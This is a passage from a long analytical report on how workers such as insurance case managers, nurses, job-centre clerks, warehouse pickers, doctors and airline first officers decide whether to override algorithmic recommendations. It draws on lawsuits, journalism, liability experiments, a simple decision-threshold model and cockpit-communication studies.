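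UnitedHealth and the former case managers give conflicting accounts of who could grant that longer stay. UnitedHealth told a federal court, in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that its care coordinators may approve coverage but may not deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that could end in a denial. Under that rule, a coordinator could override the software in the patient's favour without asking anyone. The former case managers said they requested extensions and most were refused. If the company's account is correct, the target matters even more, because it would discourage coordinators from giving approvals they could have given on their own.

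The court has not decided any of this. Families of two dead policyholders brought the case in 2023, and UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth as Home & Community Care the following year, according to Becker's Payer's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion, and disciplined and dismissed people who deviated. The complaint cites STAT's reporting, so it is not wholly independent support for that reporting.

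Federal law barred several of the claims, but the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors (*Order*, 2026). The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted the contractor and the software together, so that figure cannot separate their effects.

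In May, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may have changed, because in September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

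### Polish job centres

Staff can also have the power to change a result but almost never use it. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help a job centre could offer them. A clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers, the computer assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that clerks did so in 0.58% of cases. But Allegheny County's hotline staff disagreed with their tool about a third of the time, even with an approval rule.

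Lack of time may explain the Polish figure, but clerks may also have worried about how their superiors would react, or believed that the computer was more objective than they were. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. For example, a clerk with too little time needs a smaller caseload, while one who trusts the computer too much needs to know how often it is wrong about people.

Clerks may have agreed with most of the profiles, so a low override rate does not prove that they were letting errors through. The rate may also understate their influence, because clerks typed in the answers. A clerk who disliked where an interview was heading could have recorded an ambiguous reply differently before the profile appeared. That would be the gaming Christin saw elsewhere, and it would not be counted as an override. The Panoptykon Foundation, which published the report, is a digital rights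 group that campaigns on surveillance, but the rate is a count and does not depend on the group's opinions. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis.

### Fifteen minutes at Kaiser

At Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care company, nurses who advise patients by telephone say that pressure to keep calls short limits their judgment. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (July 2026) draws on interviews with seven current and former nurses. They said that managers criticise nurses, or summon them to a meeting, for spending more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length counts towards a monthly score. An advice nurse told KFF Health News of a similar unwritten rule with a 12-minute limit.

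Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, one of the Kaiser nurses, stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, knowing that the call would distort her average for weeks. Another nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but held back because she feared a lower score and a reprimand. Like Zuboff's workers, this nurse adjusted her conduct to a record that no manager had yet looked at.

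The nurses also describe being penalized for departing from the software. Pa Vue, who has attended performance meetings as a union representative, said she had seen colleagues receive lower scores for using their professional opinion to go against its recommendations. The nurses said managers used to give them about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes, but now give them 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy. A nurse who doubts a recommendation therefore has less time to think it through, and may receive a lower score if she acts on her doubts.

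Kaiser denies much of this. A spokesperson said the company does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce limits on calls, and that people review the output of its quality tools. All the accounts come from nurses, several of them union representatives, and the article appeared in the month their union began negotiating a new contract. Nobody has shown that the pressure harmed patients. The nurses rarely learn what happens after they hang up, and reporters who asked the state regulator for complaints about Kaiser's call times in 2024 found none. Twenter (2026) reports in *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* that nurses were still contesting the monitoring during the September contract talks.

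### Who decides whether the context counts

Amazon's warehouses show where discretion can go when frontline workers lose it. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) followed three online communities of warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them, each from a different site. Scanners record the time between items, and software converts it into an hourly rate. Workers in the online groups said the standard for a newly hired picker, who fetches goods from the shelves, was 200 items an hour, and the expectation in peak season was 420.

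When a worker goes more than three to five minutes without a scan, the system logs "time off task", and she has to explain the gap to a manager, who decides whether to accept the explanation. A conveyor may have stopped, or the scanner may have logged her out. One worker said that managers sometimes believed him and sometimes blamed him anyway. Another thought she was lucky to be on good terms with management, because the system had recorded an hour of her work as a break.

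Human judgment therefore remains part of the system. Managers decide what a gap means, and workers have to plead their case to them. Workers said that managers can also edit the records, and that some do so to improve their own figures. Staff who restock stations or clear empty containers are not held to the hourly rate, because the scanners cannot time their work.

Pickers still find ways to disobey. If the system assigns a route with items too far apart, a picker can log out, wait five minutes until it gives the route to somebody else, and log back in to get a better one. Others print copies of the barcodes and scan them at a desk instead of walking to each shelf. Most of these covert overrides help the worker meet the company's own productivity target. Cheon and Erickson connect them to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy described among factory workers, who gained some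 sense of control by competing to beat their quotas and so produced more for their employer.

Amazon's restrictions kept this ethnography outside the warehouses, so it records workers' accounts of what managers do. People who join online forums about their job may also have more complaints, or know more tricks, than their colleagues.

### Does high status protect discretion?

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI they use in their jobs. Only some of the interviews fit a pattern in which prestigious professions keep their discretion and everyone else loses it. The six doctors fit this pattern, since they all kept the final decision and weighing up the software's output was an accepted part of their work.

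Higher rank did not always bring more discretion. Two bank managers who ran branches had little means of correcting an automated loan decision, even when they knew that medical costs or a natural disaster had caused a customer's bankruptcy. A recruiting director was free to reject the AI's recommendation, but he had to defend his choice to his team only when he did so. At the bottom of the hierarchy, a crew member at a chain said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to doing what they wanted. Between inspections, he had more discretion than the branch managers, despite having far less authority.

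| Workers | Can they depart from the output? | Cost of departing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania judges | Yes | None reported | Academic interviews |
| Recruiting director | Yes | Defending the choice to colleagues | Academic interview |
| Bank branch managers | Hardly | Little chance to try | Academic interviews |
| naviHealth case managers | Disputed | A missed target, possibly dismissal | Journalism and a lawsuit |
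| Kaiser advice nurses | Yes, by their account | Lower scores | Journalism |
| Polish job-centre clerks | Yes | Time, possible trouble with superiors | Campaign group's research |
| Chain crew members | Not officially | Complaints from an inspector | Academic interviews |

In these cases, the consequences people face for departing from a recommendation explain what they do at least as well as their rank does. The two are connected, though, because a powerful profession can more easily stop an employer from measuring how often its members depart from recommendations. Pennsylvania judges, for example, have no target for agreeing with the risk instrument.

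A better test would be a high-status group whose employer did set a target, and naviHealth's physicians may be one. Ross and Herman report that these doctors deferred to the algorithm even when case managers argued that a patient needed more time. In 2021, staff complained that the company had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The physicians may have been short of time, since UnitedHealth employs about 122 medical directors and 2,000 coordinators, or they may have had targets of their own. A naviHealth manager said that the company trains them to read every document and was unaware of the complaints. The personnel records that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show what the company rewarded the physicians for.

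Junior workers can also gain influence by organising. Kaiser's nurses petitioned against an AI tool that rated their empathy and tone of voice, and the company ended the trial in November 2024, although union representatives heard that managers might revive it. The Markup does not establish why the trial ended, so the petition may not have been decisive. The union also says it stopped another trial that would have replaced staff at confused patients' bedsides with cameras.

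The kind of evidence also varies with professional status, which may make the contrast look sharper than it is. Academic researchers studied how the judges and radiologists used a tool by observing or interviewing them. Most of what is known about naviHealth and Kaiser comes from reporters who spoke to former employees and union members, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. An ethnographer who spent a year with naviHealth's case managers might have met some who extended stays without trouble, or might have found that the pressure was worse than the reporters heard.

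The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the AI industry, has collected nurses' experiences through focus groups and workshops. Its November report, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), begins with Susan, a fictional composite nurse who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the hospital's AI scheduling system. She finds nobody and works a shift she had asked not to work. Her story illustrates what nurses complain about, but not how often it happens. The report also examines a scheduling system called Timpani. In October, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints from nurses at several hospitals in the HCA chain that Timpani ignores their shift preferences. Susan's problem differs from that of the Kaiser nurses or the case managers because she is willing to object and no target deters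 her. Relaxing a target or giving her more time would not help her unless the hospital also gave someone on the ward the power to change the schedule.

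## Who is blamed when an override turns out wrong

A worker with permission and time to reject a recommendation may still follow it because she is afraid of being wrong. If she overrides a correct sepsis alert and the patient dies, the record will show that she dismissed a warning, but she can point to the protocol if she follows a false alert. The consequences she would face for each mistake may affect her decision as much as what she knows about the patient.

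### The override threshold

A simple decision rule shows how strong this effect could be. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let

- q be the worker's probability that the recommendation is wrong
- F be the personal cost of following a wrong recommendation
- O be the personal cost of overriding a right one
- k be the effort of overriding, which she pays whether or not she turns out to be right.

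If she follows the recommendation, her expected cost is qF. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − q)O + k. A worker moved only by personal cost therefore overrides when

q > (O + k) / (O + F).

If O and F are both 4 and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 50%, so she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If O is 8, F is 1 and k is 0.5, the threshold is 8.5/9, or about 94%, so she would follow a recommendation she believed had a 90% chance of being wrong. If k exceeds F, the threshold is above 100% and she never overrides, however certain she is that the recommendation is wrong.

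Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse at UC Davis, may have been in that last position. An unnecessary blood test would have had almost no effect on her personally, while getting a doctor's approval would have taken some effort. Under this rule, she would not have overridden the alert even if she had been certain it was wrong. The term k can also include any penalty that comes with every override, right or wrong, such as the lower scores that Kaiser's telephone nurses described.

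Most workers also care what happens to the patient. Suppose that overriding a right recommendation does the patient X units of harm, that following a wrong one does Y units, and that the worker gives each unit a weight of w alongside her own costs. The threshold becomes

(O + k + wX) / (O + F + wX + wY).

If either mistake would do 10 units of harm and w = 1, the threshold of the worker who started at 94% falls to 18.5/29, or about 64%. If following a wrong recommendation would do 20 units of harm and overriding a right one only 5, as might be true of a large volume of fluid for a patient with failing kidneys, her threshold falls to 13.5/34, or about 40%. Someone who thought only of that patient would override at 20%, so fear of blame still makes this worker too slow to object.

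Blame had made the threshold for overriding a recommendation too high here, so concern for the patient lowers it. If an employer punished staff only for following wrong recommendations, the threshold would be too low, and concern for the patient would raise it.

Workers act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would actually get. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors interviewed about AI in psychiatry worried about legal trouble if their assessment differed from a tool's recommendation. One thought a doctor who trusted the machine would also be at fault if the patient died. About as many of the Canadian nurses described earlier worried about accepting a wrong recommendation as about dismissing a correct one. That would fit a threshold near 50%, but the survey did not measure how much blame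 the nurses expected.

### A default that is costly to leave

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model an algorithm whose recommendation gives the decision-maker information but also becomes a default. Someone who departs from the default and turns out to be wrong faces an extra penalty, which might be an audit, a malpractice suit, or just the regret of having ignored good advice.

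Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a test. She assigns a loss of 1 to a needless test and 3 to a missed illness, so she should order the test when the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends the test, and she would lose a further 6 if she rejected that advice and missed the illness. She will then order the test at any probability above 1/(1 + 3 + 6), or 10%. If she puts the probability at 15% after taking the recommendation into account, she orders a test that she would otherwise have thought unnecessary. In the notation above, F is 1, O is 9 and k is zero, so she has to be 90% sure that the patient is healthy before she overrides the algorithm, compared with 75% without the penalty.

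Penalizing a doctor for wrong overrides makes decisions worse because she stops acting on information that only she has. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this penalty makes any recommendation worse than none. The penalty matters most in uncertain cases, since a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis does not expect to be wrong.

They propose that designers make the algorithm recommend the cautious option less often when staff are afraid to reject it, and let it answer "don't know" in some cases. In their simplest example, the doctor and the algorithm each see a random number between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if the sum is at least 1. The table shows this example with an invented loss of 1 for either mistake and, where there is a penalty, an extra 6 for wrongly rejecting a recommendation to test.

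| What the doctor receives | Penalty for a wrong override? | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | No | 25.0% |
| "Test" or "don't test" | No | 12.5% |
| "Test" or "don't test" | Yes | 16.0% |
| The same, with "test" given less often | Yes | 15.2% |
| "Test", "don't test" or "don't know" | Yes | 9.5% |

In the last row, the algorithm returns "don't know" in the 38% of cases where its number is least informative, and the doctor relies on her own number. Part of the improvement comes from having three answers instead of two, which would cut wrong decisions from 12.5% to 8.3% even without a penalty. The gain is larger with the penalty because the doctor can use her judgment in the uncertain cases without fear of being penalized.

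Many systems show a risk score without an explicit recommendation, and staff treat a high score as an instruction. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that these systems withhold intermediate scores. Staff then have less information, but their decisions can still improve if they had been following the scores mainly out of fear.

Letting the software return "don't know" works as a remedy only if nobody blames the doctor for what she does next. A patient's lawyer could ask why she sent the patient home after that result, and a hospital could respond by making the test compulsory in uncertain cases. The remedy also doesn't address confident mistakes. An algorithm may mistake the blood counts of leukaemia for sepsis with high confidence, and the nurse would face the same penalty as before.

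### Mock jurors and the unusual dose

Courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*), so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system that the hospital used routinely. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

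Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. The researchers ran the survey in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, after excluding about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table rearranges the average ratings from both studies by the dose the doctor gave.

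| Participants | Dose given | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2020 | Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| US adults, 2023 | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German adults, 2023 | Unusual | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

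In 2020, participants rated a doctor 1.22 points lower if she went against the AI, whether she gave the ordinary dose or a different one. The gap in the US was much smaller in 2023, but the two surveys worded the question differently, so this does not prove that jurors have become less impressed by AI.

A doctor controls only whether to follow the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants in 2023 rated accepting it 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, which gives the doctor a clear incentive to comply. When it recommended the unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it about the same, which leaves the doctor free to use her own judgment. Because a sepsis alert usually prompts standard treatment, a clinician who overrides one departs from both the software's recommendation and standard practice, the combination that American participants judged most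 harshly in both years.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient than the public but, like the public, rated accepting standard advice higher (6.03) than rejecting it (5.31). They came from four academic hospitals, and few of them may have had a court-appointed expert's experience.

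These ratings cover only cases in which a patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice is wrong may reduce her overall legal risk by rejecting it, because a patient who recovers has no reason to sue. The participants also heard no expert witnesses, who would normally argue over the treatment in a real trial.

### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

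In a study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested a more damaging situation, in which the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether he or she had met the duty of care. Garris (2025), in the Brown medical school article *Fault Lines*, notes that the team recruited "only everyday people" and no radiologists. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives the results for 652 people who read about the bleed and 682 who read about the cancer. The figures below show the percentage who sided with the patient or the patient's family.

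| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and misses a problem in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a problem was much more likely to lose the lawsuit if the AI had found it, but gained no significant protection if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. A hospital that measures how often its alerts are false could therefore give its staff a defence as well as better information.

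The experiment did not include a radiologist who accepted a false alarm. Such a mistake usually leads to another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but seldom ends in a lawsuit. In the decision rule, O is large and F is small, and a radiologist can most easily avoid a lawsuit by ordering the scan. Bernstein told Axios he was concerned that this would encourage defensive medicine.

His group's next experiment suggests that jurors may forgive an override if the doctor has visibly formed her own view. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), 282 mock jurors considered the same brain bleed, which the AI had again detected. About 75% (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it both before and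 after seeing the result.

The researchers changed two things at once, so the benefit could come from looking twice or from looking first without the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, allows for both explanations. The difference matters because a second reading takes time. A nurse on a busy ward could more easily write down her impression of a patient before opening an alert than examine the patient twice.

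### Who can be sued, disciplined or struck off

All these experiments put a doctor on trial, so they don't show how jurors would treat a nurse. Jurors might excuse a nurse for following an alert if her employer had told her to, but judge her more harshly than a doctor for rejecting one. Nurses and doctors are also likely to face different penalties outside court.

In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers in most American states are the liable party if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. Research cited in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) has consistently found that people regard physicians as more liable than health care organisations, AI vendors or regulators.

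A liable clinician often does not pay the damages, because employers are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence at work. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, tells clinicians that they owe patients a duty of care when they use AI, and that its schemes cover negligence claims. But as *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out, a lawsuit can still harm a clinician professionally and personally. For a salaried nurse, the harm would be mainly an investigation, a damaged reputation and possibly the loss of her job.

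A complaint to a licensing body is made against the individual clinician, whoever pays the damages. HSJ (2026), a British health service journal, reported the first such complaints about clinicians' alleged inappropriate use of AI. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, received eight in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. Of the 2025 complaints, it investigated two and closed six at an early stage. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four in 2025 and one in 2026 by early July, although Britain has far more registered nurses than doctors. These numbers are very small, and HSJ does not report whether any case involved a clinician who had overridden a correct recommendation.

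A malpractice claim requires an injury, but an employer can discipline a worker for departing from protocol even if no patient was harmed and the override was right. Discipline is therefore probably the more immediate worry for frontline workers. However, employers seldom publish disciplinary records, and the evidence consists of individual accounts such as Beebe's.

Clinicians risk liability whether they accept or reject an AI recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a clinician who follows an incorrect recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. It cites a report that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The review advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation.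 If an employer requires this only for overrides, it raises k and creates the deterrent that Sterz and colleagues described. Requiring a brief reason in both cases would avoid favouring compliance, but it would double the paperwork.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, wants to move more liability to organisations. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that in November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended when those products injure patients. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms by which a vendor can pass its legal costs to the customer.

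Such a shield would protect a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, but might not protect one who rejected a correct recommendation, because in that case the product did not cause the injury. Suppose O and F both start at 4 and the shield reduces F to 1. If overriding takes no extra effort, the override threshold rises from 50% to 80%. Doctors would be safer from lawsuits but more inclined to follow bad advice. A law that protected reasonable decisions both to follow and to override would avoid this, but it would make it harder for some injured patients to win compensation from their doctors.

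*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* observes that no professional body can strike a software company off a register. Lawsuits and contracts therefore matter more in holding developers accountable. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have stopped developers from using a worker's failure to override as a complete defence. Some companies have begun to accept part of the risk voluntarily. Tanner reports that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance.

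### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In some accidents, people blame the nearest operator, who had limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about medicine. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) adds that staff usually remain responsible for their decisions but have no say in whether their employer adopts the system, and that managers expect them to decide faster once it arrives.

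Elish's idea applies when the system fails and the worker does not stop it. It does not describe Bernstein's radiologists, who made their own mistake while the AI worked properly. In the decision rule, it therefore affects F. With O at 8 and k at 0.5, raising F from 1 to 8 would lower the threshold from 94% to 53%. Holding workers responsible for the recommendations they follow can therefore make them more willing to object, but only if they could have noticed the error and had the power to act on it.

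The idea is harder to apply when an institution pays. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family that month, and prosecutors later decided that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone and could have braked, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Uber had earlier cut from two operators per car to one.

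In the Uber case, the company paid the family and the operator got the criminal record. Under vicarious liability, a hospital can similarly pay the damages while the nurse is investigated. Such cases are compatible with Elish's idea as an account of who carries the blame, though they would count against it as a claim about money. The Uber case also shows that an operator can be partly at fault and still take more than her share of the blame.

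*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested who gets blamed when people would like to blame the AI. Each of the 199 American participants judged two of four fictional accidents involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

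In 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on how one calculates the shift, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of all going to the company. This finding supports Elish's concern that blame can land on the nearest person, but the experiment did not test whether a user's rank or lack of authority makes a difference.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow use of joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect all the damages from any one defendant at fault. Suppose jurors assign 60% of the fault for a $100,000 injury to a hospital and 40% to a nurse. If each defendant owed only their own share, the hospital would pay $60,000, and the patient would have to seek the rest from the nurse or her insurer. Under joint and several liability, the patient could collect the full $100,000 from the hospital. The nurse would still be found 40% at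 fault, and her employer or licensing board could act on that finding.

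## What airline crew studies show about challenging a superior

A junior worker who challenges a recommendation has to face her superior immediately, whereas a lawsuit over an override may never come. Much of the research on challenging a superior comes from airlines. The captain commands the aircraft, and the first officer is second in command and shares the flying. A serious mistake by either can kill them both, so the first officer has good reason to point out danger and the captain has good reason to listen.

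In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 delayed their landing at Portland, Oregon, because of a problem with the landing gear, and kept working on it until the fuel ran out. Ten people died. Accounts of the crash disagree about whether the junior crew failed to speak up or the captain failed to listen. According to HeliOps' *The Real Cost of Silent Leaders*, a trade magazine article, the first officer noticed the fuel problem, but nobody challenged the captain until it was too late. In Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a summary of a 1998 study, the flight engineer, who monitored the aircraft's systems, brought up the fuel repeatedly while the captain's attention was elsewhere.

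Cooper, White and Lauber reviewed jet accidents worldwide from 1968 to 1976 and found more than 60 in which, as at Portland, a breakdown in crew teamwork played a significant part. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), who studied how crew members correct each other's mistakes, noted that lower-ranking crew often failed to get senior colleagues' attention or change their decisions.

Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), training that began in the early 1980s. It teaches junior crew to state their concerns clearly, sometimes using a set sequence of increasingly blunt phrases, and teaches captains to invite those concerns and act on them. Early courses focused on correcting individual errors, and later ones paid more attention to teamwork and the airline's culture.

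### How rank becomes a judgment of competence

Status characteristics theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and three colleagues set out in 1977, explains how rank could make juniors keep quiet and seniors ignore them. People already associate some visible differences, such as sex, race or rank, with ability. Unless something shows that such a difference has no bearing on the task, they treat it as a clue to who will do the task well. So before anyone has done anything, everyone in the group has an idea of how competent each member is, including themselves. These expectations influence whom the others ask for an opinion, who volunteers one, whom the group believes, and who gives way in a disagreement.

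Researchers who use the theory write the last step as an equation. When two people disagree, the probability that one of them sticks to her own answer is

P = m + q(e₁ − e₂),

where m is how often people hold out against an equal, e₁ is how competent she expects herself to be, e₂ is how competent she expects the other person to be, and q is how strongly the gap affects her. Suppose that m is 0.6, q is 0.2, and rank alone creates a gap of 1 (all invented figures). The captain would stick to his answer 80% of the time and the first officer 40%, so the first officer would give way three times as often. The equation has no term for who is right, so it fits best when neither person can easily prove the point.

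If Berger and his colleagues are right, low rank may also have caused some of the self-doubt that kept Wachter's medical student quiet about the catheter.

In 1998, Milanovich, Driskell, Stout and Salas tested whether cockpit rank affects how people judge a colleague's abilities. They gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled a pilot and the other a copilot. The students rated both on competence, intelligence, leadership, verbal ability and teaching ability. The researchers included teaching ability because it had nothing to do with flying. Psych Safety reports that the students rated the pilot higher on every measure.

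Some of this may have been sensible, since airlines generally promote people who fly well and the students could have learned something from the label "pilot" that the biographies left out. The higher rating for teaching is harder to justify, although captains do teach first officers informally. The students were also judging people on paper, so the experiment does not show how much rank affects a real crew during a flight.

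If rank shapes what the captain expects of the first officer, making first officers more assertive will solve only part of the problem. A captain may take a blunt warning from a junior as a breach of their relationship and miss the information in it. Psych Safety mentions one case in which assertiveness made the senior person more hostile. It also notes that a first officer who defers to the captain will be assertive with someone more junior, which suggests that deference depends more on who they are speaking to than on personality.

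### What crew members say about their own silence

In a study published in 2012, Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew at a European airline how often they had spoken up about safety. Crew members said they had stayed silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning. The table shows the averages and the main reasons for silence by role, as reproduced in the aviation blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017). Pursers are the senior cabin crew. Each person could give several reasons for one occasion when they remembered staying silent.

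| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 261 | 334 | 307 | 849 |
| Average share of concerns raised | 87% | 31% | 28% | 58% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Belief that speaking would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |
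| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Lack of experience | 14% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The overall figure of about half combines very different rates across crew roles, and flight attendants made up nearly half of the sample. First officers, whose silence most directly affects the flying, said they raised fewer than a third of their concerns. The captains' 87% is not really comparable, because a captain has no superior on board.

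Pursers spoke up less than the flight attendants they supervised, so silence did not simply increase as rank fell. Pursers deal with both the cabin and the cockpit, and 70% of them mentioned a conflict between safety and efficiency, so they may have been more reluctant to delay a flight. Age, gender and length of service made no difference to how often people spoke up. A first officer may therefore stay silent more because of his current position than because he is new.

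Only 11% of first officers gave status as a reason for staying silent, and only 13% gave a lack of experience. These low figures do not necessarily count against status characteristics theory, because the survey could capture only concerns that people remembered having. A first officer who concluded that the captain must know better would no longer have had a concern to suppress, and so would not have reported staying silent.

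First officers' most common reason for not challenging a captain is fear of damaging a relationship. Even a correct challenge can do that, so in the decision rule for overrides this reason belongs in k, the harm a worker bears whether or not she turns out to be right. A rule that protects people from punishment for mistaken challenges would not reduce this harm.

Bienefeld and Grote's 2014 follow-up, *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems*, analysed survey answers from 1,490 aircrew. Within a team, higher-status members felt safer speaking up, and this sense of safety statistically explained at least part of the link between status and speaking up. Crew members also felt safer when their leaders seemed to welcome contributions. When pursers had to raise something with the cockpit, their speaking up was linked to how safe they felt within their own cabin team, but not measurably to how safe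 they felt with the pilots. Support from immediate colleagues may therefore help someone challenge a more powerful group, although a one-time survey cannot establish cause and effect.

In interviews, 19 first officers working in Turkish aviation gave similar reasons for staying silent, including the captain's manner, fear of damaging relationships and a sense that speaking up was futile. Some relied on the captain's greater experience, as status characteristics theory would predict. Others did not know the rules and procedures well enough and need better technical training, whatever the captain is like. The researchers linked the first officers' reluctance to a national culture that accepts hierarchy, but interviews in one country cannot test that explanation, and crew at the European airline reported many of the same fears.

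### What the cockpit recordings contain

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit voice recorder transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. The transcripts contain 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked each turn in which someone mentioned a hazard or expressed concern. They found at least one such turn in all but two of the accidents, and on average they marked 14% of the turns in a transcript.

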